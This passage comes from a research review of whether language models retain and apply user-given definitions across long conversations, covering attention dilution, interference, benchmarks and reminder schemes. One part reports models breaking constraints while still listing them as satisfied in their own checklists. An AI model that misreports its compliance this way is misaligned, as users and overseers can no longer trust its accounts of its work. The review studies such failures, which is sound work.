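A thin initial margin for familiar words could connect these findings. Suppose that, right after the definition, a model prefers the right meaning by a score of 4 for an invented word and by only 1.5 for a familiar one, because interference lowers the familiar word's score by 2.5. The model answers correctly for both words. If 2,000 tokens of conversation then weaken both definitions by 2, the scores become 2 and −0.5, and the model gets only the familiar word wrong. Patel and colleagues recorded only the most probable query,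 so their results would show a loss for familiar words and none for invented ones, even though the conversation had weakened both definitions equally.

The example uses invented numbers and leaves out the help that a plausible word such as "overpaid" gets from its usual meaning. But it shows that errors can increase with distance even if interference does not. Alternatively, interference itself may increase, for instance because models rely more on what they learned in training as the text gets longer, as Fu and colleagues argue.

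An accuracy test would not distinguish the two possibilities, but the scores could. Researchers could insert a long conversation between the definition and the question in Wang's prompts and measure S for "doctor" and for the neutral words as the conversation grows. If both scores fall together, length weakens definitions in general and a constant amount of interference determines which words fail first. If the score for "doctor" falls faster, the usual meaning is gaining strength. In the published prompts, only a few words separate the definition from the question.

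## Whether long conversations and later talk weaken a definition

A long conversation adds text that competes with a definition for the model's attention, puts the definition further back in the context, and may introduce subjects related to the defined word. Comparing a short prompt with a long conversation varies all three at once, so it can't show which one weakened the definition's effect.

### How extra text dilutes attention

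Suppose that one token in the definition scores 6 points higher than each of n other tokens, which all have the same score. Its attention weight is then

e⁶ / (e⁶ + n)

Since e⁶ is about 403, the token gets 29% of the weight when n is 1,000 and 4% when n is 10,000. A bigger lead delays the decline.

| Other tokens | Lead of 6 | Lead of 10 | Lead of 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29% | 96% | 99.9% |
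| 10,000 | 4% | 69% | 99% |
| 100,000 | 0.4% | 18% | 92% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.04% | 2% | 55% |

To keep half the weight, the token needs a lead equal to the natural logarithm of n, the number of other tokens. That lead is 6.9 for a thousand other tokens and 13.8 for a million, so it only doubles when the text grows from a thousand tokens to a million.

Bansal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Let's (not) just put things in Context*, call this effect score dilution. They prove that if at least m other tokens score within Δ of the right one, its weight is at most 1 / (1 + m·e^−Δ). They also tested Alibaba's Qwen3 models, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, on finding a one-line bug in 5 to 10,000 lines of code and a single faulty entry in a bank's transaction log. Accuracy fell sharply as the text grew. Letting the models reason before answering helped with short texts but hardly at all with long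 ones. The researchers argue that the reasoning tokens depend on the same attention, so they cannot pick up much from a line that gets almost no weight.

These tasks involve more than dilution. A longer program has more lines to check, many of them similar to the faulty one, and the model has no description of the bug beforehand. By contrast, a request to "move the clinic" contains the word whose definition the model needs.

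Real models can avoid some of this dilution. Most irrelevant tokens may score far lower than the calculation assumes, and designers can also change the softmax. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) describes a method that multiplies every score by s·log N, where N is the number of tokens in the text and s is a constant. If the right token leads the others by g, its lead becomes g·s·log N, and the others together get about N / N^(gs) times its weight. That ratio does not grow with the text if gs is at least 1. Sparse attention can instead give low-scoring tokens a weight of exactly zero. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) reports that one such method lets a fixed number of important tokens keep their weight however long the text becomes.

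Later talk also cannot change how the model represents the definition, because the model computes its representation of each word only from the text up to that point. Later talk weakens only the connection from a later request back to the definition.

Dilution by itself affects familiar and invented words alike, so it could explain the 2023 result only together with interference.

### Position in the text

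The effect of distance depends partly on where the definition appears. *The First Drop of Ink* (Gao, Chen and Huang, 2026) summarises earlier research which found that models give more weight to information at the start and end of a long text than to information in the middle. A system prompt comes first, which gives a definition there an advantage over one that a user gives half an hour into a conversation. The later definition also soon loses the benefit of being recent, which helped both models in the 2023 dialogues.

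*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes attention in long texts as often spreading thinly or going mostly to the latest part, unless an obvious keyword points further back. An odd string like "flimmock" would be such a keyword, and "clinic" could be one if nobody has used it for anything else in the conversation.

A model may also have trouble telling positions apart. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) points out that two distant positions can contribute almost equally to an attention score, so a head cannot use position to separate the right passage from a distractor. That would matter when a user changes a definition, because the assistant has to know which version came last. The paper also says that the highest score among irrelevant tokens is likely to rise as the number of tokens grows, so a single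 unlucky match can outscore the definition even if the average irrelevant token is harmless.

### Talk on a related subject

Gao and colleagues tested the effect of content separately from length by keeping the length fixed. They gave three models a question, a passage containing the answer and enough other passages to reach lengths of up to 128,000 tokens. Some of these were on the same subject as the question but did not contain the answer. The rest were either random Wikipedia passages or repetitions of a few sentences such as "The grass is green."

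Accuracy fell as the share of related passages rose, and it fell most steeply at the beginning. In one test, 58% of Qwen2.5-7B's total drop in accuracy came when the first 10% of the filler was replaced with related passages. If accuracy had fallen steadily, that change would have caused 10% of the drop.

Softmax explains the shape of the curve. In an illustration from the paper, the right passage scores 9, a related passage 8 and an unrelated one 1. Alongside 100 unrelated passages, the right one gets 97% of the weight. If ten of those 100 become related, its share drops to 21%. If the other 90 do too, its share falls to about 3%, a smaller drop because the right passage had already lost most of its weight.

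In practice, removing only some of the related passages helps little. Gao and colleagues found that filtering helped mainly by shortening the text, and that removing related material brought a large gain only when almost none was left. Both the amount of text and its content therefore matter.

If a user calls the Thursday review "the clinic", an hour of talk about train tickets should weaken that definition less than a few minutes about hospital appointments. By the same reasoning, the talk about salaries in the 2023 dialogues should have made the definition of "overpaid" harder to keep. Talk about other meetings could compete even with the definition of an invented word like "the flimmock".

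Gao and colleagues asked factual questions that didn't require the models to override a word's usual meaning. Their results are evidence about whether a model finds a definition, but not about whether it uses that definition instead of the meaning it learned in training.

### Returning to remembered facts

Fu and colleagues tested whether irrelevant text makes a model rely more on its training. For each model, they collected 300 questions to which it gave the same answer from memory every time. They then gave it a passage that supported either that answer or a different one, and surrounded the passage with increasing amounts of irrelevant text. Only the amount of irrelevant text changed with length, so the passage's wording and related talk can't explain the trend.

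Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B both followed the passage less often when it contradicted what they had learned in training, by up to 10 points for Llama. As the text got longer, both models went back to the answer from training more often. This increase was especially clear for Llama, which can handle longer texts.

Fu and colleagues describe this as a growing reliance on stored knowledge. But as with familiar words in long dialogues, the same result would appear if the passage lost influence and stored knowledge gained none. They counted only answers that matched one of the two sources, so the counts cannot distinguish the two possibilities.

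A second experiment gives some support to the idea that the passage's influence weakens. The researchers applied STRING, a technique that replaces large distances between tokens with smaller ones that were more common in training. It improved answers when the text contained the right one and made them worse when the model had to rely on memory. Changing only how the model handles distance therefore shifted the balance between text and memory. The researchers did not report this test on the passages that had shown the original effect, so this evidence is indirect.

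Both models could still find a made-up fact hidden in long, irrelevant text at least 98% of the time when asked for it directly. Like an invented word, a made-up fact doesn't conflict with anything the model has already learned, so the contrast looks much like the one in the 2023 dialogues. However, the two tests used different questions, and a fair comparison would put known and invented names into the same passages.

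Models may revert less often with a user's definition than with a passage that could be wrong about a fact, since a user can hardly be wrong about what they mean by "the clinic". The models in this study are also small and old by the standards of late 2026.

### A prior that weakens with context

A study from September 2026 seems to point the other way. Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *The Direction of Ignorance*, measured how much models rely on the overall frequency of words when they predict the next one. They showed that a model's prediction splits into two factors:

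P(next token) ∝ (overall frequency of the token)^λ × (fit with the context)

The exponent λ measures how much the model relies on token frequency. At 1, common tokens get their full advantage, and at 0 they get none. When the researchers had a small Llama model continue "we can find the", λ was lower after "In the Louvre" than after "In this world", because mentioning the Louvre narrows down what comes next far more.

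They then followed λ through 200 Wikipedia passages. It started high, fell quickly and levelled off. When they shuffled the tokens in each passage, which did not change its length, λ stayed high. When they joined two articles at token 100 or 200, λ jumped at the join before falling again. Reliance on word frequency therefore depends on how informative the text is rather than on length itself.

This does not contradict Fu and colleagues, because the two studies concern different kinds of prior knowledge. The frequency prior favours commas and words like "the" whatever the subject. The association between "clinic" and doctors belongs to the other factor in the formula, the fit with the context, because "clinic" is part of the context. A model with a λ of zero could therefore still look for a doctor's appointment. A remembered fact about a table tennis player also belongs to the fit with the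 context, because the player's name brings it up.

The added text also differed. Fu and colleagues added material unrelated to the question, while each further sentence of a Wikipedia article helps to predict the next. Toni Liu and colleagues also measured λ over only the first few hundred tokens, far less text than an hour's conversation contains. Their result still rules out the general claim that models fall back on every kind of prior as text accumulates.

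### One sentence between the redefinition and the question

Goworek and Dubossarsky provide the most direct evidence on whether later talk weakens a definition. They tested Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on 870 redefinitions, which they made by pairing each of 30 common English words with every other in both directions. The words were 10 nouns, 10 verbs and 10 adjectives.

In their example, the model is instructed to interpret "letter" as if it were "mouse" and then complete "The cat chased the tiny gray". Without the redefinition, the average probability of the natural word ("mouse") was 18%, and that of the other word ("letter") was 0%. With it, the natural word fell to 2% and the other rose to 59%. The model clearly applied the redefinition when the sentence to complete came right after it.

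The researchers then inserted one sentence between the redefinition and the question, without saying it was related to either. Some sentences used a word normally, as in "The mouse eats crumbs". Others put the wrong word in the same place, as in "The letter eats crumbs", which makes sense only if "letter" means a mouse. The two kinds of sentence and the two directions of redefinition make four cases.

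| Redefinition | Sentence in between | Name for the relation | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Letter" means mouse | "The letter eats crumbs" | Reinforcing | Redefinition survives almost unchanged |
| "Mouse" means letter | "The mouse eats crumbs" | Compatible | Redefinition weakens but still prevails |
| "Letter" means mouse | "The mouse eats crumbs" | Competing | Preference reverses |
| "Mouse" means letter | "The letter eats crumbs" | Contradicting | Preference reverses |

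Without a redefinition, the same sentences had little effect. "The letter eats crumbs" did not lead the model to call mice "letters". The natural word became about 5 percentage points more probable. So the reversals required both the redefinition and the sentence.

In the compatible case, a normal use of "mouse" is evidence that the word has kept its old meaning, but it isn't evidence about what to call a letter. The new meaning loses some support without any other word gaining it. Goworek and Dubossarsky call this dilution, which is different from the dilution of attention by extra text. In the competing case, the sentence uses the old name for the thing that was supposed to be renamed.

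The compatible and competing cases could easily occur in a chat. The remark about a daughter who is at the clinic until four is compatible, and a remark that the Thursday review ran late last week is competing. The contradicting case is less likely, because few people would call a doctor's practice "the Thursday review".

The researchers repeated the experiment on 56 pairs with four other phrasings of the instruction. One said that the redefinition held "for the rest of this conversation", as a user's definition normally does. The pattern was the same, so telling the model that a definition is permanent evidently did not protect it. The largest average change in a word's probability from a single sentence was 52 percentage points.

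These figures measure which word the model writes, which does not always show how it interprets that word. If a user goes back to saying "the Thursday review", it is not a mistake for the assistant to do the same, and it may still interpret "move the clinic" as defined. One of the other phrasings told the model to change only how it read the words, not how it used them. The pattern still appeared, although a model following that instruction would have had no reason to write the redefined word. Part of the effect may therefore come from the model's tendency to repeat words it has just read.

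The study has other limits, most of which Goworek and Dubossarsky acknowledge. It covers one model, which answered without reasoning first. Pairing each of the 30 words with every other produced redefinitions that no user would choose, such as "truth" for "run". The 870 pairs also reuse the same words and sentences, so they amount to far fewer than 870 independent tests. The study included no invented words or long conversations.

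### An ordinary use as a further account of the 2023 result

A familiar word can still appear in its usual sense after it has been given a new definition. For example, someone may mention a real clinic after defining "the clinic" as a meeting. An invented word such as "flimmock" has no usual sense, so a long conversation may supply evidence against the new meaning of a familiar word but none against the meaning of an invented one. This could explain why the definitions of familiar words weakened in the long dialogues of 2023 and those of invented words did not. The explanation is an inference from the intervening-sentence results, and Goworek and Dubossarsky did not propose it for the dialogue experiment.

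Invented words would have an advantage only with this kind of evidence. A user can return to the meeting's old name just as easily after calling it "the flimmock" as after calling it "the clinic", and returning to the old name was the more damaging of the two cases in the experiment.

The account also does not fully fit the 2023 dialogues, because their instructions ruled out later uses of "overpaid" and allowed only general talk about pay. The inserted sentences in the 2026 study always contained one of the two words, so its results do not extend to such general talk.

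This explanation is more plausible for everyday chats, where users are free to mention a real clinic. If it is right, a short conversation with several ordinary uses of the word should weaken the definition more than a long one with none, whereas the long conversation should weaken it more if the cause is diluted attention.

### Changes inside the model during a conversation

A conversation can also change how a model represents a subject internally. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied Gemma 3, an open Google model with 27 billion parameters. They gave it yes-or-no questions with both the true and the false answer, and found a direction in its internal vectors that separated the two. The margin is positive when true answers lie further along that direction than false ones.

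The first test was a game in which the user announces that it is opposite day and that every answer should be the opposite of the real one. The margin shrank a great deal after this announcement and turned negative after two example questions with reversed answers. The announcement is much like a local definition because it gives "yes" and "no" new meanings for one conversation. The two examples strengthened this convention, so later talk does not always weaken one.

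The researchers then looked for a direction that opposite day did not reverse, and tracked it through longer conversations. In one, the assistant talks about the spiritual power of chakras and eventually describes itself as a god. The margin for questions about chakras became negative, while the margin for basic science hardly changed. The model's accuracy followed the same pattern, falling from 78% to zero on questions about chakras but only from 99% to 95% on general facts.

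The researchers replayed these conversations as though Gemma had taken part, although someone else had written most of them. The margins still changed. They changed much less after a story that was plainly science fiction, even one about a similar subject. In a staged argument between two copies of a model about whether they were conscious, the margin swung back and forth depending on which side was speaking. Lampinen and colleagues interpret this as the model playing a role rather than acquiring new knowledge.

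These results make it unlikely that an earlier passage fades at a steady rate while the rest of the model stays the same. What people say about a topic changes how the model represents it, but mostly doesn't affect unrelated topics. By analogy, a conversation about medicine could change how the model represents "clinic" when the word comes up again, but one about trains probably would not.

The study applies to definitions only by analogy, because it measured whether the model represented answers as true, not how it interpreted a word. The researchers also did not establish that the direction they tracked causes the model's answers. The changes were weaker in a 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma and small in a 4-billion one, so they may be stronger in the larger models that people use as assistants.

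### Instructions spread over several turns

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026) is the best-known evidence that conversations degrade performance, but it has little to do with length. The paper split complete instructions into pieces, and a simulated user revealed at most one piece per turn. Across 15 models and six tasks, scores were on average 39% lower than when the models received the whole instruction at once.

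No task required more than 20,000 tokens, and most fit into 8,000. In a separate test with two models, the drop appeared even when the instructions were split into only two pieces. The models kept 95% of their original performance when they got all the pieces in a single message, so dividing the instructions did not by itself cause the drop.

One of the database tasks includes a local definition. The user asks for large stores, suggests defining size by the number of products, and then explains that a store is large if it has more products than the average store. Across all the database tasks, GPT-4.1 scored 93.0% when given the full instruction, 86.5% when the instruction was split into pieces within one message, and 46.0% when the pieces were spread over several turns.

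Laban and colleagues attribute much of the loss to models answering too soon. A model guesses the missing details, then builds on its own wrong answer even after the user supplies them. They also found that models gave too much weight to the first and last turns. Scores in the best attempts fell by only 16%, while the gap between good and bad attempts more than doubled, so the models could often still do the task but did it far less reliably. Scores improved when the user repeated all earlier details at every turn, but they stayed below the single-message level.

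Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, replied that the models had not lost any ability and that vague, piecemeal requests were the problem. They argue that guessing early is sensible for a model trained to be helpful, and that the model then treats the user's silence about its guess as approval. They had a second model, which they call a mediator, rewrite the conversation as one complete request before the assistant answered. GPT-5.2 scored more than 90% with full instructions, 48.5% with instructions given in pieces, and 72.6% when the mediator rewrote those pieces.

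They also tried Mem0, a tool that stores facts from a conversation and retrieves them later. It raised GPT-4o-mini's average score from 53.6% to only 56.5%, while the mediator raised it to 73.9%. If the models had just forgotten what the user said, retrieving it should have helped more.

Geng Liu and colleagues go further and argue that neither larger models nor better training alone can close the gap, because the conversation leaves out information about what the user wants. That is hard to accept for this test, because the user has given every piece of information by the last turn, and the same pieces in one message are enough for a good answer.

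A training method from May 2026 counts against the claim more directly. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) first trained five open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters to hold back or ask for a missing detail until they had everything they needed. They then used each model as both teacher and student. The teacher saw all the pieces in one message, while the student saw them spread over a conversation. Training pushed the student's word probabilities in the final answer towards the teacher's.

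On maths problems spread over several turns, Llama-3.1-8B improved from 44.7% to 71.7%, about the same as its original score of 71.5% with the whole problem in one message. The first stage alone raised it to 55.6%. All five models reached 92% to 100% of their original single-message scores, although the smallest became 7.6 points worse at single-message problems. With a little extra training, the models also improved greatly on the database tasks. The simulated users were cooperative and never changed their minds, except in a small additional test where they corrected false values. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* describes a framework for the harder case, in which users also revise what they want.

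Remembering a definition given once is in some ways easier than following an instruction split across several turns, because the definition is complete from the start and the assistant doesn't have to guess at missing parts. The 39% drop is therefore a poor estimate of how often assistants lose definitions. But the definition goes unused for an hour, while each piece of a split instruction matters to the task as soon as it is given. The two problems become more alike after a first mistake, because the assistant may build on a mistaken reply about a doctor's appointment as it builds on an early guess.

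Learning to wait for missing details would not help with "move the clinic to three", because no detail is missing. The self-teaching stage is a more promising remedy. The definition could appear right before the request in the teacher's conversation and an hour earlier in the student's, and training could move the student's answers toward the teacher's. Chen and colleagues did not try this, and it would help only to the extent that the teacher uses the new meaning instead of the usual one.

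## Whether the definition is forgotten or remembered but not applied

To find out whether an assistant has forgotten a definition, researchers copy the conversation and ask in the copy, "What did I say the clinic was?" They don't simply ask in the original conversation because a correct answer would put the definition back into the recent text, and the assistant would then probably apply the definition correctly to the next request.

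### One rule and two copies of the conversation

Zhu and Yuan's StateTrack-Bench uses this method. Each conversation has one standing rule, such as never recommending a product that costs more than $50. The user then makes several requests on related subjects, which never repeat the rule and later make it harder to keep. At turn 3, 5, 7, 10 or 12, the conversation splits into two copies. In one, the user makes an ordinary request to which the rule applies, and in the other, the user asks the model to list all its current instructions.

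Let b be 1 if the model follows the rule in the first copy and 0 if it doesn't, and let r be 1 if it restates the rule correctly in the second. Over N tests, the share of rules recalled but broken is

SIC⁺ = (number of tests with r = 1 and b = 0) / N

SIC stands for State Integrity Collapse. Zhu and Yuan also define the reverse case, SIC⁻, in which a model follows a rule it cannot restate.

The rules concern numbers, formats, personas, facts and if-then conditions, and each model is tested 25 times on each kind. An answer counts as a success only if it follows the rule and does what the user just asked.

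| Model | Success rate | Failures in 125 tests | Rule recalled | Rule not recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 100.0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.4% | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Pro | 96.0% | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 95.2% | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.4% | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90.4% | 12 | 10 | 2 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 62.4% | 47 | 43 | 4 |

The models could restate the rule in 70 of the 79 failures, or 88.6%. Gemini-3.1-Pro accounts for 47 of the failures, but the share is similar without it, at 27 of 32, or 84.4%. Models broke a rule they could restate in 8.0% of all tests, and in 3.6% when Gemini is excluded. The average success rate fell only slightly, from 90.9% at turn 3 to 90.0% at turn 12.

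### Doubts about the main figure

In the main test, Zhu and Yuan checked a model's recall of a rule only when the model had failed to follow that rule. The result would be much the same if models could restate rules about 90% of the time whether or not they followed them.

Some failures may also have nothing to do with the rule, because an answer that follows the rule but gets the request wrong still fails. Zhu and Yuan scored the rule and the request separately in a smaller audit of 70 answers. They reported that 30 answers failed overall, and 17 of those had followed the rule.

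The other 13 broke the rule, and the models could restate it in only three of these cases, which is the reverse of the main result. The ten cases where they couldn't all came from Gemini and Claude. Gemini restated the rule in none of its ten tests, though it had done so after 43 of its 47 failures in the main test, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. Claude may have scored low more because it declined to state the rule than because it forgot it. In one printed case it followed the rule and then refused to state it. The benchmark's prompt template presents the rule as a system instruction, which a model may decline to disclose.

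The paper's results by kind of rule are also inconsistent. Its table gives GPT-5.4-mini an average of about 89%, which would mean 14 failures instead of two. The table also includes figures such as 90.4%, which 25 tests cannot produce. The averages in the paper's text are more believable because they convert to 11 failures on facts, 15 each on numbers and formats, 18 on personas and 20 on if-then rules, which add up to 79.

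### Counting errors after 50 turns

Zhu and Yuan avoided most of these problems in a longer check by leaving out Gemini, testing recall after every answer, and scoring the rule separately from the request. They gave six models 12 rules about numbers, formats and conditions. The models followed the rule in 94.4% of answers at turn 12, 95.8% at turn 30 and 90.3% at turn 50. At turn 50 they broke it in seven of 72 answers, and each time the model could restate the rule.

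Five of the seven failures involved rules about numbers. Recall of those rules was still 100% at turn 50, but compliance was 79.2%. In all five, the model had to count something in its own answer. One rule in the benchmark, for example, requires every reply to end with its exact word count in brackets, and a model can recall that rule perfectly but still miscount the words.

This is good evidence that models sometimes break rules they can recite, but weaker evidence that a long conversation causes them to, because counting their own words is difficult for models in a first reply too.

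### What carries over to definitions

Using a definition such as "the clinic" requires no counting or formatting, so the closest rules in StateTrack-Bench are the factual ones, which give the model a fact or a user preference to keep. Models did best on these, succeeding 93.7% of the time, compared with 88.6% for if-then rules. That gap is nine failures in 175 tests, so it could be due to chance, but nothing suggests that facts are especially hard to keep.

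Models can fail to follow formatting instructions even within a single prompt. *Did You Forget What I Asked?* reports that compliance fell by 2% to 21% when the prompt also contained another task. It fell most for rules about the end of an answer, presumably because the model has to write the rest of the answer before applying them. These prompts didn't redefine any words, so the results are a poor guide to how a model will handle a defined term such as "the clinic". *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026) provides more direct evidence, finding that the GPT models it tested rarely have trouble applying a definition in their context.

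The factual rules are still an imperfect substitute for definitions. The name of a user's project is more like "the flimmock" than "the clinic", so the benchmark measures little of the interference from a word's usual meaning. Its prompt template also states that the rule applies to every response, whatever the topic. A user who defines a word in passing doesn't specify this, and the model may never treat the remark as something to retain.

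### Other studies that test recall and use separately

*Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (Kruthof, 2026), the source of the term "knows-but-violates", also has models restate the rules in a copy of the conversation. Kruthof gave seven models 38 research briefs, each with five to eight firm limits. Over six turns, a user pressed for improvements with requests such as "Make it more novel". The models' final restatements of the brief were 97.3% accurate on average.

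With Claude Opus 4.6 as judge, the share of the models' proposals that departed from at least one limit despite a correct restatement ranged from 7.9% for GPT-5.4 to 93.4% for Llama-3.3-70B. With GPT-5.4 as judge, the range was 42.1% to 98.7%. The share evidently depends heavily on the judge, and Opus classed about nine in ten of these cases as stretching a limit rather than clearly violating it. Human raters found a violation in 36.6% of the proposals written under pressure and 7.7% of those written in one turn.

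When the models broke a limit, they usually still listed it in their final checklist, and they never flagged one as broken. A yes to "Are you still using my definition?" is therefore weak evidence that the model is still using it.

Kruthof kept the conversations short on purpose, and the longest filled only 6.3% of a model's context window. This makes forgetting an unlikely cause, but the study cannot show the effect of longer conversations. The pressure probably explains much of the result, since a request to add another component can conflict directly with a limit on cost or scope. By contrast, a request such as "Move the clinic to three" doesn't conflict with the definition of "clinic".

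In *Know It, Act on It*, Feng, Ma and Chersoni (2026) tested models on tasks closer to a personal assistant's work. They wrote conversations that revealed 1,000 preferences of invented users, and tested each preference twice in separate sessions, once with a direct question, such as "Do I have any seasonal allergies?", and once with a task where the preference should matter, such as planning a spring picnic. Claude 4.6 Sonnet recalled 99.3% of the preferences that users had stated outright. On average across the different ways of revealing a preference, however, even the best systems acted on no more than about two-thirds of the preferences they recalled.

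Recall was much worse when a preference came up only as a detail of another task, such as polishing an email about sneezing. Claude recalled 49.0% of these preferences, and the best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash, recalled 56.1%. A definition given in passing falls between the two conditions, because the user states it outright while discussing something else. For such definitions, forgetting may be a bigger problem than the StateTrack-Bench results suggest.

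Feng and colleagues also examined 722 cases in which Mem0, a memory tool running on GPT-4o-mini, had answered the direct question but failed to apply the preference in the task. Adding the original passage to the prompt fixed 30.7% of them. A plain statement of the preference, such as "This user has a pollen allergy", fixed another 53.0%. Neither addition fixed the remaining 16.2%.

Only about one in six of these failures came purely from not applying information that was plainly in view. An assistant can pass a recall test because the question mentions allergies, then overlook the allergy when a request about picnics doesn't mention it. A defined word can serve as a reminder of its own definition, but working conventions such as "keep my mornings free" have no such cue, so failures to follow them should look more like the allergy case.

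### Twelve facts over 200 turns

The most encouraging result comes from a much longer conversation. Ma and Liu (2025), in *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models*, gave models 12 facts or rules at the start, such as a project's code name. Every later user message contained 400 to 800 words of irrelevant text, some of which contradicted the facts. GPT-4o still had all 12 right at turn 142, when the researchers ran out of time, and a DeepSeek model did at turn 200.

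But at every turn, the user also asked for a summary of the session or for an answer that depended on the facts. GPT-4o often repeated the facts word for word, so the latest copy was usually only a turn or so back. The test shows that models can keep track of facts through a lot of noise when those facts keep coming up, but it doesn't show what happens to a definition that goes unmentioned for an hour.

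The repetition may even have been essential. Ma and Liu say the conversation stayed within the models' context windows, but 142 messages of 600 words come to about 114,000 tokens, so more than about 14,000 tokens of replies would have exceeded GPT-4o's 128,000-token window. If the opening message dropped out of the window, the model could still have copied the facts from its own summaries.

### Restating the rule before each answer

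Software can be designed to supply this kind of repetition. Zhu and Yuan's version puts a block with the active rule before each answer, rewrites the rule as a condition that a program can check, and has the model retry up to twice if its answer fails the check. At turn 12, this raised Gemini's success rate from 54.0% to 78.4% and Claude's from 88.0% to 96.0%. Zhu and Yuan attribute 62% of the recovery to the block alone, which uses about 13% more tokens. These figures are approximate, since the same table lists a score of 99.2% for GPT-5.4, which is impossible with 25 tests per depth.

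They also tried a single reminder after a failure, which led to full recovery in 49 of the 79 cases and none in 12. Kruthof's results were also mixed. Having the models revisit the brief after turns 2 and 4 reduced knows-but-violates cases from 55.4% to 36.0% for Qwen3-235B, but only from 93.4% to 92.1% for Llama-3.3-70B. By contrast, in *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, which used single prompts, a reminder restored compliance to 90–100%.

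A larger test suggests that newly stated rules work well even late in a chat. In *SEQUOR*, Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) ran 50-turn conversations using rules about style, format and length that real users had given to chatbots. With one rule from the start, accuracy fell by an average of 26% between the first turn and the last, and by up to 12% for the best model. When the user replaced the rule, accuracy returned to its first-turn level before falling again, this time faster, so the models had not become worse at following rules in general. The researchers didn't test whether the models could recall the rule. They also dropped the oldest turns for models with short context windows, so in some cases the rule may no longer have been in the model's context.

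These studies all restate rules, but Wu, Court and Elsner (2026), in *Are These Programmers Ripe Enough to Eat?*, restated definitions of familiar words. They gave 150 common Mandarin nouns new meanings, so that the word for "programmer" might mean "apple", and had nine models translate sentences containing them into English. With one definition just before the sentence, the models used the new meaning 75.1% of the time. With two, three or five copies in the same place, they used it 75.5%, 73.2% and 71.7% of the time, so repetition alone did not help. Putting one copy before the sentence and one after it raised the rate to 84.2%, and moving the earlier copy to the start of the prompt raised it to 86.6%.

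The prompts were short, so the models very probably had not lost the definition. Repeating it in the right place still improved the results by about 10 points, more than one would expect if repetition only helped models recover a lost definition. Repetition may also help them use the new meaning instead of the usual one. Wu and colleagues included no invented words, so they could not test whether repetition would help as much with those.

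This suggests putting the definition of "the clinic" at the end of the prompt, after the user's request. Repeating it five times at the top of the chat would probably waste tokens.

### Rules that the user has changed

Repeating a definition makes models more likely to use it, even when it should no longer apply. In one version of the translation test, the prompt told the models to ignore the new meanings. The models still used those meanings 61.9% of the time when two copies of the definitions appeared together, and 77.8% of the time when one copy appeared at each end of the prompt.

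The same thing happens when a user changes a rule and the model keeps restating the old one. Zhu and Yuan tested this with 35 conversations under each of three conditions. In one conversation, the user first asked for every answer to end with "END" and later changed the ending to "DONE".

| What the model received | Answers that followed the old rule |
|---|---|
| The conversation only | 1 of 35 (2.9%) |
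| The conversation and a reminder of the old rule | 26 of 35 (74.3%) |
| The conversation and a reminder of the new rule | 0 of 35 (0.0%) |

The models handled a changed definition almost perfectly unless the software inserted a reminder of the old one. If a user says that "the clinic" now means Friday's call, an automatic reminder that it means Thursday's would send most requests to the wrong meeting. An outdated reminder can be far worse than none, at least for models that follow the conversation well without reminders.

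Weaker models can keep following old rules without any reminder. In *Dead text or binding clause?*, Haoyuan Zhu (2026) had users ask for several extra functions in a piece of code and then withdraw one of the requests. The 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B still wrote the withdrawn function in 1.1% of cases when users had made two requests, and in 40.3% when they had made eight. Two stronger models did not do this. Rewriting the rules still in force as a single new list made the error considerably less common in Qwen3-8B.

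Naming a withdrawn rule in a reminder can also make a model more likely to follow it. In *StateWise* (Varshney and Yadav, 2026), Llama-3.1-8B followed withdrawn rules 14.8% of the time when given an accurate list of its current rules, about as often as with no list. The rate rose to 38.0% when the list also included the withdrawn rules under a heading with an instruction not to follow them. Mentioning an old rule isn't always harmful, since Haoyuan Zhu found that a one-sentence note about the withdrawal helped somewhat. Still, "the clinic means Friday's call" is a safer reminder than "the clinic means Friday's call, no longer the Thursday review."

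Asking the model to keep its own list of rules may not work either. When Varshney and Yadav told the untrained Llama model to write down its current rules before each answer, the list was right on 0.3% of turns, and compliance with active rules fell from 79.3% to 58.7%. Training raised the list's accuracy to 92% on familiar kinds of rule, but the model then followed withdrawn rules more than twice as often as before, so it had learned to track the rules but not to obey changes to them.

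A further round of training fixed much of this. The model was trained on pairs of its own answers. In most pairs, one answer followed a withdrawn rule and the other didn't, and the model learned to prefer the one that didn't. On a test that included new kinds of rule, the relapse rate fell to 9.4%, below the original model's 13.0%. *When Instructions Change* (2026) also trained models to track which instructions are still in force, and the largest gains came in conversations where the instructions changed.

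## How well current models follow definitions they can and cannot see

A model can only follow a definition that is in the text it reads. The strongest models of late 2026 follow nearly every definition that a prompt states plainly, so most of their errors with definitions may occur because the definition is missing from the prompt. Zengqing Wu and Chuan Xiao make the best case for this view in *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (November 2026). They asked models questions that depend on a local definition, first without the definition and then with it.

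### Definitions stated in the prompt

As a preliminary check, Wu and Xiao tested models on the 1,244 contest questions that redefine a symbol or word, such as the one that sets π to 462. In 2023, the largest models in more than half of the model series did no better than chance on these questions. OpenAI's GPT-6-astra now follows the redefinition on 99.8% of them (two or three errors), and GPT-5.6-terra on 95.0% (about 62 errors).

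The models may have been trained on these questions, which have been public for years. But they probably hadn't just memorised the answers that fit the redefinitions, because when Wu and Xiao removed the redefinitions, both models gave the usual answer about 98% of the time.

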